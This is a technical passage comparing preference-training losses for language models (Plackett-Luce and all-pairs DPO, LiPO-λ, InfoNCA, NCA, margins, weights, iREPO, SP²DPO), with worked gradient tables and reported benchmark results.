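All-pairs DPO has three terms, one for each pair:

$$\log\big(1 + e^{s_B-s_A}\big) + \log\big(1 + e^{s_C-s_A}\big) + \log\big(1 + e^{s_C-s_B}\big)$$

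The last term is the same in both. The difference is that the Plackett–Luce form has A beat B and C in a single choice, while all-pairs has A beat each of them separately. At the start of training, when every implied reward is zero, the two losses push on the responses as follows. (The push is the rate at which the loss falls as a response's implied reward rises.)

| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
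| Plackett–Luce | +0.67 | +0.17 | −0.83 |
| All-pairs | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

All-pairs leaves B where it is, because its win and its loss cancel. The Plackett–Luce form pushes B up slightly and lowers C more than it raises A. This imbalance grows with longer lists. With seven responses, the last is pushed down nearly twice as hard as the first is pushed up.

The losses also respond differently to mistakes. Suppose the model overrates C, giving it an implied reward of 2 and A and B rewards of 0. When A is chosen over the other two, the Plackett–Luce loss pushes C down by 0.79 and B by 0.11. The all-pairs loss, in comparing A with each of them, pushes C down by 0.88 and B by 0.50. Under Plackett–Luce, the downward pushes from a single choice total at most 1, and most of that goes to the most overrated response.

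### Starling's reward model

The same loss can train a reward model, with the model's score $r_\theta(x,y_i)$ in place of $s_i$. The best-known example is *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, which Zhu, Frick and colleagues built from Llama 2 7B Chat and trained on Nectar's rankings of seven responses. The loss for each prompt has six terms. The first compares the top response with all seven, the next compares the runner-up with the remaining six, and so on. *Starling-RM-34B* used the same loss and data with a larger model, Yi-34B-Chat.

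Training on whole rankings takes no more compute than InstructGPT's method of keeping a prompt's pairs together, since either way the model scores each response once. The reason to use it was a proof by Zhu and colleagues that, given enough data, fitting whole rankings is more precise than splitting them into pairs. Starling's model card doesn't compare the two losses on Nectar, so Starling isn't evidence that this advantage holds in practice. According to the card, the reward model probably shares GPT-4's preference for longer responses and certain formats. A better loss wouldn't fix that, because it would only make the model reproduce GPT-4's rankings more closely.

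### Listwise losses against all-pairs DPO

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compared several losses on the same lists of scored responses. The prompts came from a dataset of Reddit summaries and a dataset of Anthropic's dialogues. A T5 model with 770 million parameters wrote eight responses to each prompt. An 11-billion-parameter model compared every pair of responses, and each response's score was its average chance of winning. The researchers trained the smaller model on these lists, then had PaLM 2 compare its output with reference texts.

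| Loss | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| All-pairs DPO | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett–Luce DPO | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% |
| Squared error on each score | 39.9% | 22.0% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1 point. The Plackett–Luce form did no better than all-pairs. The squared-error loss, which trains each implied reward toward the response's own score, did very badly. The scores are win probabilities, which are never negative, so at the start of training this loss raises the probability of every response, including the worst.

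LiPO-λ, the researchers' own method, is all-pairs DPO with a weight on each pair. The weight grows with the gap between the two responses' scores. It also depends on where the model being trained currently ranks them, so errors near the top count most. For the same gap in scores, a pair ranked first and second has about 20 times the weight of a pair ranked seventh and eighth.

LiPO-λ beat all-pairs DPO by 3.1 points on dialogues and by 1.2 on summaries, though the margins of error for summaries overlap. With an 11-billion-parameter model instead of the small one, the leads were 1.0 and 1.4 points. Human raters picked LiPO-λ's summary as the best of three 40% of the time, against 19% for all-pairs DPO, but the average ratings were closer, at 3.80 and 3.63 out of 5.

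Another test used human rankings of three responses, without scores. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons and all-pairs DPO won 25.5%, a difference of only two or three of the 155 test prompts.

### Scores as shares of probability

A ranking has no place for ties or for the size of a gap. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, use the judge's scores instead. Their InfoNCA loss turns the scores $g_i$ into shares that add up to one, and trains the model's implied rewards to produce the same shares:

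$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{g_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{g_j/\alpha}}$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how strongly the shares favor the top score. In the bread example, ratings of 4, 4, 2 and 1 become shares of 0.46, 0.46, 0.06 and 0.02 when $\alpha = 1$. The tie between A and B needs no special treatment, and the loss pushes C down slightly less than D. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the top response's share approaches 1, and with two responses the loss becomes ordinary DPO.

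With InfoNCA, as with DPO, the probability of even the best response can fall. A second loss, NCA, addresses this by giving each response its own target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big[ q_i \log \sigma(s_i) + \frac{1}{K} \log \sigma(-s_i) \Big]$$

Each response's term is lowest when $s_i = \log(K q_i)$. For answer A, this is log(4 × 0.46), or about 0.6, so the model should end up more likely to give A than the reference model was. For D it is about −2.4.

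The researchers trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback with each loss and compared the results with three versions of DPO. The last column shows how often people preferred each model to the one trained with DPO on random-rejected pairs.

| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random-rejected | 7.34 | 90.6% | – |
| DPO, best against each of the other three | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
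| DPO, all-pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

The gains are modest and may not come from the scores. With only two scored responses per prompt, InfoNCA got 7.38 and 90.7%, about the same as DPO, and it improved when the third and fourth responses were added. People also liked DPO about as much as the new losses when it was trained on pairs of the best response and each of the others. Those pairs never mark a mediocre response as chosen, whereas three of the six pairs in all-pairs DPO do.

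Chen and colleagues found a much larger gain on a dataset of reasoning problems that had only one pair of responses per example and no scores. Mistral 7B averaged 35.7 on eight tests after training with NCA and 25.5 after DPO. Keeping the chosen response's probability from falling seems to have mattered more there than richer labels did in the chat experiment.

### Three ways to use a gap

A developer can also keep the pairwise loss and include the judge's score gap in it. Let $d$ be the difference between the two responses' implied rewards (or their reward model scores), and let $g$ be the gap between the judge's scores, converted to the same units.

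- **A margin** goes inside the sigmoid: $-\log \sigma(d - g)$. The model has to put the chosen response ahead by more when the gap is larger.
- **A weight** goes outside it: $-g \log \sigma(d)$. A pair with a gap of 3 counts as much as three copies of a pair with a gap of 1.
- **A target** replaces the sigmoid with a squared error: $(d - g)^2$. The model should reproduce the gap itself.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes $d$ up for a pair with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 3, at the start of training and after $d$ has reached 2.

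| Loss | Gap 1, $d=0$ | Gap 3, $d=0$ | Gap 1, $d=2$ | Gap 3, $d=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Weight | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Target | 2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |

A margin makes little difference at first, but it keeps the pair with the wide gap affecting training for longer. A weight keeps the ratio between the two pairs at 3 to 1 throughout. Only the target can pull responses closer together. It does this to the pair with a gap of 1 once $d$ has reached 2, because the model has then separated the responses more than the judge did.

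The losses also differ in how much damage a wrong gap does. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the model has learned it exactly. The judge might report a gap of 1, exaggerate it to 3, or prefer the wrong response by 3.

| Loss | Correct gap | Exaggerated gap | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Margin | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Weight | 0.27 | 0.81 | 2.19 |
| Target | 0 | 4 | 8 |

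Only comparisons within a row matter, because the learning rate can rescale a whole row. The push from a margin cannot exceed 1, so a bad label at most doubles it here. With a weight, the wrong response gets eight times the push that a correct label gives. A target is the most vulnerable to bad labels, because its push grows without limit as the error grows. The mistaken 10s that Argilla found in UltraFeedback would have produced some of the widest gaps in the dataset.

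### Tests of margins and weights

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, compared margins and weights on the same pairs. They also tested a new source of margins. A judge sees two preference pairs and says in which one the preference is stronger. Training then uses the model's current implied gap on the weaker pair as the margin for the stronger one:

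$$-\log \sigma(d_{\text{strong}} - d_{\text{weak}})$$

If the implied gaps are 1 for the stronger pair and 2 for the weaker, the push on the stronger pair is 0.73, compared with 0.27 under plain DPO. The researchers treat $d_{\text{weak}}$ as a fixed number in each update, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. They also cap it and compute it from a slowly changing copy of the model, which keeps training stable.

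They trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback six times with each loss. To determine which of two preferences was stronger, they used UltraFeedback's scores in the main experiment and GPT-4.1-mini's judgments in a smaller one with 5,000 pairs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

| Loss | Full dataset | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 11.7% | 7.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 11.7% | 8.4% |
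| Margin equal to the score gap | 12.4% | 10.4% |
| Weight equal to the score gap | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| Margin from a weaker preference | 14.2% | 11.1% |

The uncertainty is about 1 point in each case. Margins from score gaps clearly helped only with the small dataset, and weights didn't clearly help with either dataset. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found the reverse for reward models, where weighting by preference strength worked better than a margin.

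Margins from weaker preferences gave the best results, with a gain of 2.5 points on the full dataset and 3.4 on the small one. But this method also gives stronger preferences more weight. For every original pair, the researchers drew two random comparisons between pairs and trained on the stronger preference in each. A pair with a stronger preference than 90% of the others would therefore be used about 3.6 times, and one stronger than only 10% would be used 0.4 times. The average is two, so the method may also have benefited from more updates per pair.

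In another version, every pair appeared equally often as the stronger one. That model predicted UltraFeedback's labels much better than plain DPO (80.0% against 71.2%), mainly because it got more of the close pairs right. But its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was only 12.3%. Chittepu and colleagues suspect it fitted noise in the close pairs.

### Training toward a target gap

The main test of a target is *iREPO* (Le, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which uses several small ranking models as judges and turns their votes into a target. If nine judges split 6 to 3, the odds are 2 to 1 and the target is log 2, or 0.69. A split of 8 to 1 gives 2.08. These log odds are already in the units of the Bradley–Terry model, unlike a difference between ratings. But a unanimous vote gives an infinite target, so a developer would need a cap. Current judges seldom change their verdicts, so repeated votes from a single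 judge would hit that cap on most pairs.

The researchers trained Phi-2 and Mistral 7B on prompts from UltraFeedback and averaged their scores on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. In the first round, every method used the dataset's own responses. Phi-2 scored 63.1 with iREPO and 62.5 with DPO, and the scores for Mistral were 64.3 and 63.5. TruthfulQA accounts for three-quarters of iREPO's gain for Phi-2 and all of it for Mistral. Some versions of UltraFeedback contain prompts from that test, which makes the gain harder to interpret. The new labels also came from different judges, so the loss wasn't the only change.

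With Mistral, iREPO's lead over DPO grew from 0.7 points to 1.7 after two more rounds, but by then iREPO was training on new responses from the model itself, so those results are weak evidence about the loss. Increasing the number of judges from 5 to 21 made almost no difference, which suggests that measuring the score gap more finely helped little.

### A temperature for each pair

SP²DPO (He et al., 2026) uses a different $\beta$ for each pair. Three AI annotators (Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) estimate how large the difference between the responses is and how confident they are that the label is right, both from 0 to 1. The product of the two estimates determines $\beta$, which ranges from 0.03 for a doubtful or trivial difference to 0.3 for a large and certain one.

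This is provably different from a weight. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two log-ratios, before multiplication by $\beta$. The loss gradient with respect to $\Delta$ has magnitude $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$.

| | $\Delta = 0$ | $\Delta = 10$ | $\Delta = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.3$ | 0.150 | 0.014 | 0.0007 |
| $\beta = 0.03$ | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.011 |

The important pair starts with ten times the push, but the pushes are about equal by the time $\Delta$ reaches 10. After that, the trivial pair gets the stronger push. So a high $\beta$ makes the model learn a pair sooner but also stop learning from it sooner. The researchers describe a high $\beta$ as stronger enforcement, which is true only early in training.

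They trained four models on 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs and compared their length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2. For DPO, they chose the best of three values of $\beta$ for each model.

| Model | DPO, best $\beta$ | SP²DPO, all annotators | SP²DPO, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 7.5% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.1% | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.6% | – | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.8% | 34.2% | 34.2% |

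The best version of SP²DPO beat DPO on two models, by 0.1 and 1.1 points, and lost on the other two. The researchers chose that version by its score on the same benchmark, and they had more options to choose from than they did for DPO. The default version, which combines all three annotators, was slightly behind DPO wherever they tested it. It beat random values of $\beta$ by 0.8 to 2.2 points, so the annotations probably carry some information. But the annotations took nine calls for each pair (three annotators with three prompts each), or about 540,000 in all, and trying three values of $\beta$ worked about as well.

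### Why pairs are still the usual format

Memory use may be one reason. Training on seven 500-token responses, each with a 200-token prompt, means processing 4,900 tokens together, compared with 1,400 for a pair. But a developer can put fewer prompts in each batch, and OpenAI already handled up to nine responses at a time when training InstructGPT's reward model. None of these studies measures memory use, so how much it matters is a conjecture.

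The format of the available data is probably a bigger obstacle to training on whole rankings and score gaps than a lack of tools. A volunteer added NCA to TRL, a widely used training library, and Liu and colleagues took their losses from an open-source ranking library. Margins and weights need only one more number per pair. But Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets consist of pairs, and the tests of iREPO, SP²DPO and margins from weaker preferences all began with a version of UltraFeedback already reduced to pairs.

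Some evidence suggests that the middle of a ranking is too noisy to help much. By the earlier estimate, a judge mislabels pairs of adjacent ranks much more often than best-versus-worst pairs. LiPO-λ, which gives adjacent pairs little weight unless they are near the top, beat the losses that don't do this. The model that learned the close pairs best was not the best chat model. But the middle ranks aren't useless, since InfoNCA improved when it used all four responses.

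The best-supported reason is that the gains are small and uneven. Most of the gains above are between 0 and 3 points, and no method has shown a consistent advantage across several models and datasets. Other choices can matter far more. In the experiment by Melikidze and colleagues, training with ordinary DPO on best-versus-worst pairs from 30 responses, instead of random pairs, added 21 points on AlpacaEval 2.

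That result also shows that reducing scores to pairs discards less information than it seems to. A developer who uses the scores to choose pairs, or to drop pairs with a narrow gap, has already used much of the information in the scores. A minimum gap is a crude form of weighting, with a weight of zero for pairs below the cutoff and one for the rest.
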